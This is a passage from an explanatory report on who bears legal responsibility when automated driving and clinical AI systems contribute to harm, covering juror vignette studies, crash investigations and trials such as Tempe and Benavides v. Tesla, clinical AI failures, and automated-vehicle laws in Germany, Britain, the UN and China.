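| Standard | Unusual (rejected) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual (accepted) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard (rejected) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first two rows describe the same dose, and so do the last two. In 2020, a doctor received 1.22 points more if the software had recommended the dose given than if it had recommended something else, and this difference was the same for the standard and unusual doses. Doctors who gave the standard dose received 0.68 points more than those who gave the unusual one, whether or not they had followed the software. American participants therefore cared about both the dose and agreement with the AI, but agreement counted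 for nearly twice as much.

The pattern held in the later American sample but was much weaker. The effect of agreeing with the AI was 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of its earlier value. Small differences in the question or in the people recruited may explain some of this. Three of the researchers worked on both studies, so the repeat is not fully independent. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the same model of judgement fits both years, but the drop in the apparent penalty for overruling the software also matters to a doctor deciding whether to do so.

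German physicians were more lenient overall and rated a doctor who accepted the unusual dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. These physicians came from four academic hospitals and may not judge as experienced court experts would. Members of the German public were stricter than their American counterparts. How reasonable a doctor's decision looks can therefore depend on who judges it, even when the software's role is the same.

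Both teams conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. Their experiments can't show whether agreeing with the software protects doctors or disagreeing with it hurts them, because neither included a version of the case without AI.

### The missed brain bleed and the missed lung cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues did include that comparison in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. In the study, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality. For 652 of them, the abnormality was a brain bleed on a CT scan that caused irreversible brain damage. For the other 682, it was a lung cancer that killed the patient. Each participant answered one yes-or-no question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by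 artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

The researchers gave some participants the AI's false omission rate (the proportion of its "nothing abnormal" results that are wrong), which was 1%. They gave others its false discovery rate (the proportion of its alarms that are false), which was 50%. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the result for every group.

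| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist and the AI both missed the abnormality, the radiologist was judged about as harshly as when no AI was used, and the small differences could have been due to chance. When the AI found the abnormality but the radiologist missed it, the radiologist was judged clearly more harshly. This suggests that disagreeing with the software hurts a doctor more than agreeing with it helps, at least when the doctor turns out to be wrong. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates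 legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

The software's level of automation was the same in all four versions with AI. It examined the scan and reported a result, and the radiologist made the diagnosis. Yet the share of people siding with the plaintiff in the brain-bleed case ranged from 34.0% to 72.9%. This variation may be rational, because a radiologist who has received a warning has more reason to look again, so the same miss can be more careless. Jurors can learn from the level of automation that the diagnosis was the radiologist's job, but not what the radiologist knew when making it.

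Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case it shifted opinion the same way by 6 or 7 points, but with about 136 people in each group, that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that reminding people that AI makes mistakes makes them more forgiving of radiologists who do. Jurors told the false omission rate may instead have concluded that the bleed was very hard to see, because software that is right about 99% of the time when it gives an all-clear also missed it. A study could separate the two explanations by telling some jurors about a much worse false omission rate. The reminder that AI makes mistakes should then work even better, while the software's miss would no longer suggest that the bleed was especially hard to see.

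The 50% false discovery rate could also help the plaintiff. It means that half of the scans the software flags do show a bleed, and a careful radiologist might order another test for a patient with a 50% chance of a brain bleed. The participants had no plaintiff's lawyer to make this argument.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that Bernstein's group published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, with the radiologist reading the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed.

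Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. The software and its level of automation were again the same. The second reading did not help this patient, so participants were responding to how carefully the radiologist had worked. That is sensible in a negligence case, which concerns conduct. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would also reduce liability when both the radiologist and the AI miss the abnormality.

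Reading every scan twice also takes time, and the hospital decides whether radiologists have that time. A hospital that schedules only one reading, after the AI's result, may save money but leave its radiologists more exposed to blame. Radiologists can also protect themselves by ordering a follow-up scan whenever the software raises an alarm. Baird points out that this puts patients through the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and that everyone shares the cost.

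These results may explain why radiologists in the 2023 experiment with falsified AI results were slightly more likely to agree with a false alarm if it would stay on file. The prospect of a lawsuit gives clinicians a reason to defer to software labeled assistive, even though that label leaves the final decision to them.

### Why a vignette is not a verdict

The participants in these studies read a few paragraphs and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses for days, including opposing experts who contradict one another. Tobia and colleagues point out that their participants heard no expert testimony about whether to trust the AI. They also excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing comprehension checks, though including them did not change the results.

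The percentages are also shares of individuals, whereas a jury decides as a group. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 56.3% chance of favouring the plaintiff, as in the brain-bleed case without AI, at least seven would favour the plaintiff about 56% of the time. If each juror's chance were 72.9%, as when the AI found the bleed, at least seven would do so about 92% of the time. A moderate difference between individuals could therefore become a much larger one between juries. These figures are not predicted verdicts, because deliberation could change jurors' minds. The difference could disappear, for example, if a persuasive juror explained what a false discovery rate is.

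The invented cases also leave out questions that the parties to a real case would dispute. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm and that the only dispute was whether it was reasonable. In every medical vignette, the patient had been harmed. A radiologist who correctly overrules a false alarm doesn't get sued for it, so these studies measure the risk of disagreeing with AI only among doctors who turned out to be wrong. Doctors deciding how to treat a patient also have to consider how likely each choice is to cause harm.

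Some vignettes change too many things at once to test the effect of a level of automation. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* compared three ways of involving AI in a fictional legal decision. The software's function, the human's authority and the opportunities to intervene changed together, so the study cannot show which of them affected judgements of responsibility. Comparing Level 2 with Level 3 would raise the same problem, because the levels differ both in what the car does and in what the person is allowed to do.

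People may react differently to a real death than to an invented one. Awad and colleagues argue that this is a bigger problem for studies that ask people what they would do than for studies that ask them to judge someone else. They still expect emotional details, opinion pieces and community leaders to influence how the public judges a real crash.

Vignettes may be more useful for predicting settlements than verdicts. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and the parties negotiate based on what they think a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University who worked on the 2026 reading study, expects hospitals to use such findings when deciding whether to settle a case, buy an AI product or change how their radiologists work.

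## What crash investigations, court cases and clinical failures show

Real cases include details that vignettes leave out, such as earlier warnings that a driver ignored or a safety feature that a company switched off. Prosecutors have mostly charged the person who is supposed to be in control at the given level of automation, while safety investigators and one civil jury have also considered factors beyond that person's conduct. There are few cases of either kind, and hardly any medical cases have reached judgment.

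### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the system, was in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera in the cabin. The time of the alarm comes from Streetsblog SF (2019).

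| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The software reclassified Herzberg several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) reported that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard when braking could lessen a crash but not prevent it, and left the operator to brake in those cases. The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's set-up turned both off during tests.

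Uber meant the system to drive itself along mapped routes, so it would be Level 4 under J3016 even with a test driver. That classification suggests Uber was responsible, but the test driver, Vasquez, had a job much like a Level 2 driver's, which suggests the responsibility was hers.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB also listed five contributing factors. Three were failures by Uber, which assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other two were that Herzberg crossed where she did while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

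According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognized Herzberg and braked more than four seconds before impact. Either the operator or the company could probably have saved her, and a table that assigns each function to one party cannot show that.

The NTSB does not assign fault, so the ranking in its report is not a division of blame. Federal law also keeps the agency's reports out of civil suits for damages.

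In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed Uber's conduct, announced that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

This resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish described, since the only person convicted was the one closest to the machine. The resemblance is imperfect because Uber did not make Vasquez stream a show. But the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber could have expected it. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the remaining operator. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty and prosecutors never charged Uber, no criminal court compared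 her failure with the company's.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, both sides accepted that the car was Level 2 and that its driver had failed to do what Level 2 requires of a driver. The case is therefore the clearest test so far of whether a vehicle's automation level determines who is to blame for a crash.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on in his Tesla Model S. Autopilot's cruise control kept to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on a call to an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring Dillon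 Angulo, who were standing beside it.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the parties agreed before trial that McGee "did not fulfill his role as a Level 2 driver" and that he could have avoided or lessened the crash if he had. McGee also testified that he knew it was his job to notice stop signs. If the level of automation alone determined blame, these facts would have settled the case. Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash.

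The order draws on Tesla's statement of facts and describes Level 2 more strictly than SAE does. Under the order's description, the driver brakes, accelerates and steers "just as if the system is not engaged", whereas under J3016 the system performs those tasks. The order also states that SAE designates Autopilot as Level 2, although SAE leaves that designation to the manufacturer. A company's own account of its product's level can therefore become an agreed fact in a lawsuit.

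Judge Beth Bloom let most of the case go to a jury anyway. She wrote that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). McGee may have known the rule and still misjudged Autopilot, since he said he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

The judge dismissed the claim that Tesla had built this particular car badly. The jury had to consider the design shared by all such cars, and Marquette University Law School highlights two alleged defects on which she let the case proceed.

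The owner's manual for McGee's car limited Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane county road with a stop sign. J3016 treats the decision to use a Level 2 feature outside its operational design domain (ODD) as the driver's, but product liability law allows a jury to ask why the manufacturer didn't prevent that use.

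The other was weak monitoring. The car estimated the driver's attention from the pressure of hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off until the driver put the car in park and back in drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, and often reset Autopilot this way and drove on. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have given him a second. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought that a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

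In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses, the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant.

The level of automation indicated who would bear the larger share of responsibility, but not that anyone else would bear some of it. The verdict doesn't show how the jurors arrived at 33%, or how much of that they attributed to the road, the monitoring, the warnings or the failure to brake.

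Tesla had serious arguments on causation. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that McGee had never read the manual, so better warnings there would not have helped. The company also said that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

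The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None was standard in 2019, and braking for objects beside the road might cause cars to stop unnecessarily. The Chamber argues that companies will add less safety technology if juries punish them for adding some but not more.

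That argument is strongest for the braking. It is weaker for the other two features, a camera facing the driver and a restriction to mapped motorways, because General Motors had sold Super Cruise with both since 2017, so neither had to be invented. It is less certain that they would have saved Benavides Leon. The driver accelerated past the limit while searching for his phone, and he might have done the same with Autopilot locked out. He might also have watched the road if he had needed to steer.

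In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

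The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the rest of the verdict. Earlier in 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court barred another family from seeking punitive damages over a fatal crash in a Level 2 Tesla. It reasoned that the features were state of the art and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing them. Judge Bloom found her case different, partly because the record included evidence that other manufacturers had been able to avoid the danger. If only the punitive damages are overturned on appeal, the 67–33 division of fault will stand.

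### Two other Level 2 crashes

An earlier jury had sided with Tesla. In 2019 Micah Lee's Model 3 left a freeway in Southern California, hit a tree and caught fire. The survivors argued that a manufacturing defect in Autopilot had made the car swerve. According to Fortune (2023), Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on. The verdict is easy to reconcile with *Benavides* because the plaintiffs in the Lee case had to prove that one car malfunctioned, and the people harmed had been riding with the driver, whereas Benavides Leon was a bystander. Autopilot's level of automation could not help the jurors, because a feature's level does not show who was driving if the feature was off.

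On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S was on Autopilot when it left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed the two people in the Civic, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. California prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony case in the United States against a driver using a widely sold partial automation system. He pleaded no contest and in 2023 received two years' probation.

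Under Level 2 automation he was still the driver, and the prosecution treated him as one. But the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. Prosecutors relied on any driver's duty to stop at a red light, so the outcome is consistent with the Level 2 classification but did not depend on it. The plea also did not require a judge to decide whether trusting the car made his conduct less blameworthy. The victims' families sued Tesla separately.

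### A driverless car in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi, which had nobody inside, braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

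Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and followed its programming for that kind of crash, which was to pull out of traffic. The dragging therefore happened while the car was moving to reach a minimal risk condition, and it would have done less harm by staying where it was.

The car was Level 4, which implies that Cruise was responsible. That is right for the dragging but very incomplete for the first impact, because a person driving an ordinary car started the sequence. No court divided the fault between Cruise and that driver, and Cruise settled with the woman.

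Regulators and prosecutors acted mainly on Cruise's conduct after the crash. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, citing safety and Cruise's failure to disclose information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that let it avoid trial. A company's duty to report a crash honestly does not depend on its cars' level of automation.

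### Why there is no Level 3 precedent

No court is known to have decided who was responsible for a crash with a Level 3 system engaged. In February 2025, a rumour spread in China that a court had held a carmaker 70% responsible for one. The carmaker Xpeng quickly denied it, according to *L3级自动驾驶出事故责任怎么划分？* (汽车显微镜, 2026), a Chinese motoring commentary. The rumour is also unlikely to be true because China did not approve its first Level 3 models until that December. Yet the same commentary repeats the false precedent elsewhere, citing a 70–30 split as something courts have done.

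The lack of cases is unsurprising because so few Level 3 cars are on the road. As a result, no court has yet answered the hardest handover questions, such as whether a driver who took twelve seconds to respond was at fault.

### Clinical failures that never reached a verdict

Courts have decided even fewer cases about clinical AI. No reported judgment from 2025 or 2026 seems to settle who is responsible when a clinician relies on an AI system's mistaken diagnosis or treatment advice. The best-known American lawsuit over AI in health care is about insurance. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed patients' families to pursue contract claims against UnitedHealth over software it allegedly used to cut off payment for nursing care.

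*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines four systems whose failures did not lead to a verdict: a sepsis alert, a cancer advice program, an eye-screening program and a program that selected patients for extra care. Each failure had causes that none of the autonomy scales cover.

The sepsis alert came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for someone who had sepsis.

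Clinicians would remain responsible under most of the scales, because the alert only informs them. But a doctor cannot act on an alert the software doesn't send, and a nurse who has just checked seven patients without sepsis has some reason to doubt the eighth alert. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the software before they use it. If that is so, someone in each hospital had to choose a threshold and test it on local patients, a role that the tables of levels don't include. Epic later advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

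IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments for a doctor to accept or reject. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported, from internal IBM documents, that it had produced unsafe and incorrect recommendations. Its trainers had used a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. In one test case, it suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a man who was already bleeding severely. Any oncologist should have caught that mistake, so it would be sensible to hold the doctor responsible for accepting it. But a doctor elsewhere would find it much harder to notice a subtler preference that the system had picked up from the habits of the few doctors who wrote its training cases.

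Hospitals can also fail at the purchasing stage. University of Texas System auditors found that the system's MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent $62 million on a different Watson project, which never got beyond testing, and had bypassed the usual purchasing checks. The auditors did not judge the science, but such checks give a hospital a chance to ask whether a product works on its own patients, long before any doctor sees its advice.

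The eye-screening program shows how conditions in a clinic can limit automated diagnosis. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use Google's software in Thailand. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as ungradable, often because the clinic had no room dark enough to take a good one. Rejection was the safe fallback, but it meant that patients had to see a specialist on another day, sometimes far away. A patient who can't make that journey may go blind even though the software made no wrong diagnosis.

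In the fourth case, the software did what its developers had asked. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that identified patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as needing less care. Correcting this would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Whoever chose to predict cost had caused the problem, whether the program then advised a doctor or enrolled patients by itself.

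### A surgical robot and the hospital that bought it

A lawsuit over a surgical robot with no autonomy led to a clearer legal ruling than any of these programs has. In 2008 Fred Taylor had his prostate removed at a hospital in Washington State with a da Vinci robot, which copies the surgeon's hand movements. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had advised against using the robot on patients who were obese or had previously had lower abdominal surgery, and both applied to Taylor. The surgeon tore his rectum and had to finish by open surgery. Taylor suffered lasting complications and died four years later.

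The da Vinci is at the lowest level for a robot on both surgical scales, which would suggest that the surgeon was responsible. Taylor's widow argued that Intuitive was also responsible because its warnings and training were inadequate. A jury found for Intuitive in 2013.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury only about Intuitive's duty to warn the surgeon. The court held that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it and how much practice they needed first. Warning the surgeon did not fulfill that duty, because the hospital decided whether he was ready to use the robot.

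The ruling did not find Intuitive liable, and it applies Washington's product liability statute, so courts in other states may rule differently. But its reasoning would apply to many of the AI failures above. A hospital chooses whether to buy the software, sets the alert threshold, and decides whether each scan is read once or twice. It needs to know the product's limits to make those decisions, even if every clinician has read the manual.

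### What the logs settled, and what they didn't

The Tempe investigators had almost all the evidence they could want, including the software's changing classifications, the car's speed and steering, video of the operator's face and her phone records. Most cases are less well documented, and the car's manufacturer often holds the best evidence.

In *Benavides*, the crucial file was a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent the file to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. In 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found it within minutes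 on a copy of the computer's memory, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then said the file had been on its servers all along.

Both sides thought the file helped them. A video made from it showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, both less than two seconds before impact at 62 mph. McGee had accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds. Tesla could therefore argue that an attentive driver had far more time than the car did, while the plaintiffs could argue that the car had detected a person, planned a path through the place where she stood, and given no warning of her.

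Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the missing file, but ordered the company to pay the cost of retrieving it. Tesla argues that the jury should never have heard about the matter because it had no bearing on whether the car was defective. That is a fair point about the design, but if a company faced no consequences for losing its records, it would have little reason to look for them.

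Two accounts of the same drive can differ even when the log is complete. In its motion, Tesla counted an audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded that the car alerted McGee 66 seconds before impact that cruise control would not brake, and that the only later alert was a visual one as Autopilot shut itself off in the last two seconds. Both accounts can be true if the remaining warnings came in the first nine seconds of Tesla's window. But a jury would get a very different impression from "five warnings in 75 seconds" than from "about a minute of silence". Even with the data, the parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

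Sensor records can also mislead about whether a driver is paying attention. At a hearing in Aziz Riad's case, a Tesla engineer testified that the car had sensed a hand on the steering wheel, but that nobody had touched the brakes for six minutes before the crash. The car ran a red light even though the hand on the wheel had satisfied its test of attention.

Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had played the full video to regulators without mentioning the dragging, and that poor internet connections had sometimes kept viewers from seeing that part. Regulators who rely on a company to present its own recordings may also need copies of the files.

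Clinical records usually contain less detail. Wong and colleagues could measure the sepsis alert's misses because the hospital had kept the software's scores for every patient, including those it never flagged. For a single missed diagnosis, an investigator would need the software version, the threshold, what appeared on the screen and when the clinician opened it. If the hospital keeps only the signed report, nobody can tell whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the software's result. Some causes also don't appear in any device log. A perfect record of Taylor's operation would show every movement of the surgeon's hands, but not why the hospital had let the surgeon operate on Taylor unsupervised.

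## Vehicle laws that tie responsibility to the automation level

The negligence and product liability rules that decided *Benavides* are much older than automated driving. Since 2017, several legislatures have written laws specifically for self-driving cars. These laws mostly change who can be punished for bad driving and have less effect on who compensates the victim, since an insurer usually pays first whether a person or a machine was driving.

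### Germany keeps a driver in the seat

In June 2017 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz) to let people use "highly or fully automated" driving functions. BASt had used those names for its top two categories, but the Act lists required capabilities instead of using a numbered scale. The system must perform the driving task, obey traffic rules and let the driver override it at any time. It must also recognize when the driver needs to take over and give a perceptible warning early enough for the driver to do so.

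Under section 1a, someone who switches on such a function is still the driver, even while the car steers itself. Section 1b allows the driver to turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to take over "without delay" if the system requests it. The same duty applies if the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer exist. A sleeping driver could not meet this standard, though one who is reading probably could.

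The German duty to notice obvious problems resembles SAE's rule that a Level 3 user must respond to a burst tyre without being prompted. But the 2017 amendment also treats a person using a "fully automated" function, roughly SAE Level 4, as a driver with the same duties as at Level 3, whereas SAE would call that person a passenger.

Compensation depends much less on what the driver did. Section 7 makes the vehicle's keeper (Halter), usually its owner, liable for injury or damage that its operation causes, even if nobody was careless. The main exception is force majeure, which covers extraordinary outside events but not software mistakes. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault. Compulsory insurance covers both the keeper and the driver, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

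The 2017 amendment doubled the maximum a victim can recover without proving fault when an automated function causes the harm, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. It also requires the car to record the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. This log can establish who was supposed to be driving, but not whether the driver was reading or asleep when the prompt came.

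A second law, in force since July 2021, covers vehicles that drive without anyone at the wheel in an approved operating area. It creates the role of technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle. Nobody has to watch the vehicle continuously, but it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help.

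The supervisor does much the same job as SAE's remote assistant, but has legal duties that SAE's definitions do not include. The keeper must make sure that someone performs those duties and must insure the supervisor's liability. Because the supervisor is not a driver, a victim who sues the supervisor personally has to prove carelessness. Few victims would need to bring such a suit, because the keeper is still strictly liable.

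### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

German law requires the driver to take over "without delay" but doesn't specify a number of seconds. The best-known time limit is in UN Regulation 157, a technical standard that many countries use to approve Level 3 lane-keeping systems for motorways and similar roads. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h in January 2023. The regulation calls the request to take over a "transition demand".

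| Time after the demand begins | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Warn the driver and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthen the warning, for example by vibrating the seat |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded |

In the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate travels over 500 metres before it stops. If the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

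For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand that the driver take over must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver never responds. The system must also deal with an imminent collision itself, even while waiting for the driver. These requirements go further than SAE's definition of Level 3.

Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available, a check that SAE's definition doesn't include. The car must detect at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the previous 30 seconds. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and if that has no effect, it issues a transition demand.

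Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments and within the range that researchers have recommended. But it is only the minimum time the car must wait for the driver, and the regulation doesn't make a slower driver negligent. A German court could find that a driver delayed by taking eight seconds to respond, or accept a response after eleven seconds as prompt enough.

### Britain's self-driving test

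Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government decides whether to authorize each vehicle, guided by safety principles that must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

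The Act requires every authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that takes general responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This may be the manufacturer or a software developer, but it must have a good reputation and enough money. A regulator can investigate and fine this named company, whereas SAE's table lists only the "system".

Some authorized features need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the feature is engaged, this person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle is driven, such as speeding or running a red light. They are still responsible for a driver's other usual duties, such as insurance. Vehicles designed to travel without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator instead.

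The immunity lasts until the end of the transition period that follows a transition demand. The Act does not fix the length of this period, but the period must be long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally throughout, and must handle the situation safely if the user does not respond by the end. Unlike a driver under German law, the user-in-charge has no duty under the Act to notice that conditions have become unsuitable for the feature if the vehicle has not issued a demand.

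An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim, who doesn't have to prove negligence or a defect in the car. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

The 2024 Act became law in May of that year, but most of these rules are not yet in force. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, after further regulations. In June 2025 it brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. Until the government authorizes private cars, someone who uses a hands-free feature in Britain is still the driver and has no immunity.

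### China's draft law and court guidance

China's legislature held its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. Public comment closed on 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). In November, 郑 still described the text as a draft. An unofficial English translation, *Draft Revision*, shows how the revised law would classify vehicles.

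The draft uses SAE's term "dynamic driving task" but not its level numbers. An automated-driving vehicle performs the whole task in place of a driver under the conditions it was designed for, while a driver-assistance function performs only part of it. The ordinary rules apply to a car that has only assistance or whose automated function is off. This puts the boundary between SAE's Levels 2 and 3.

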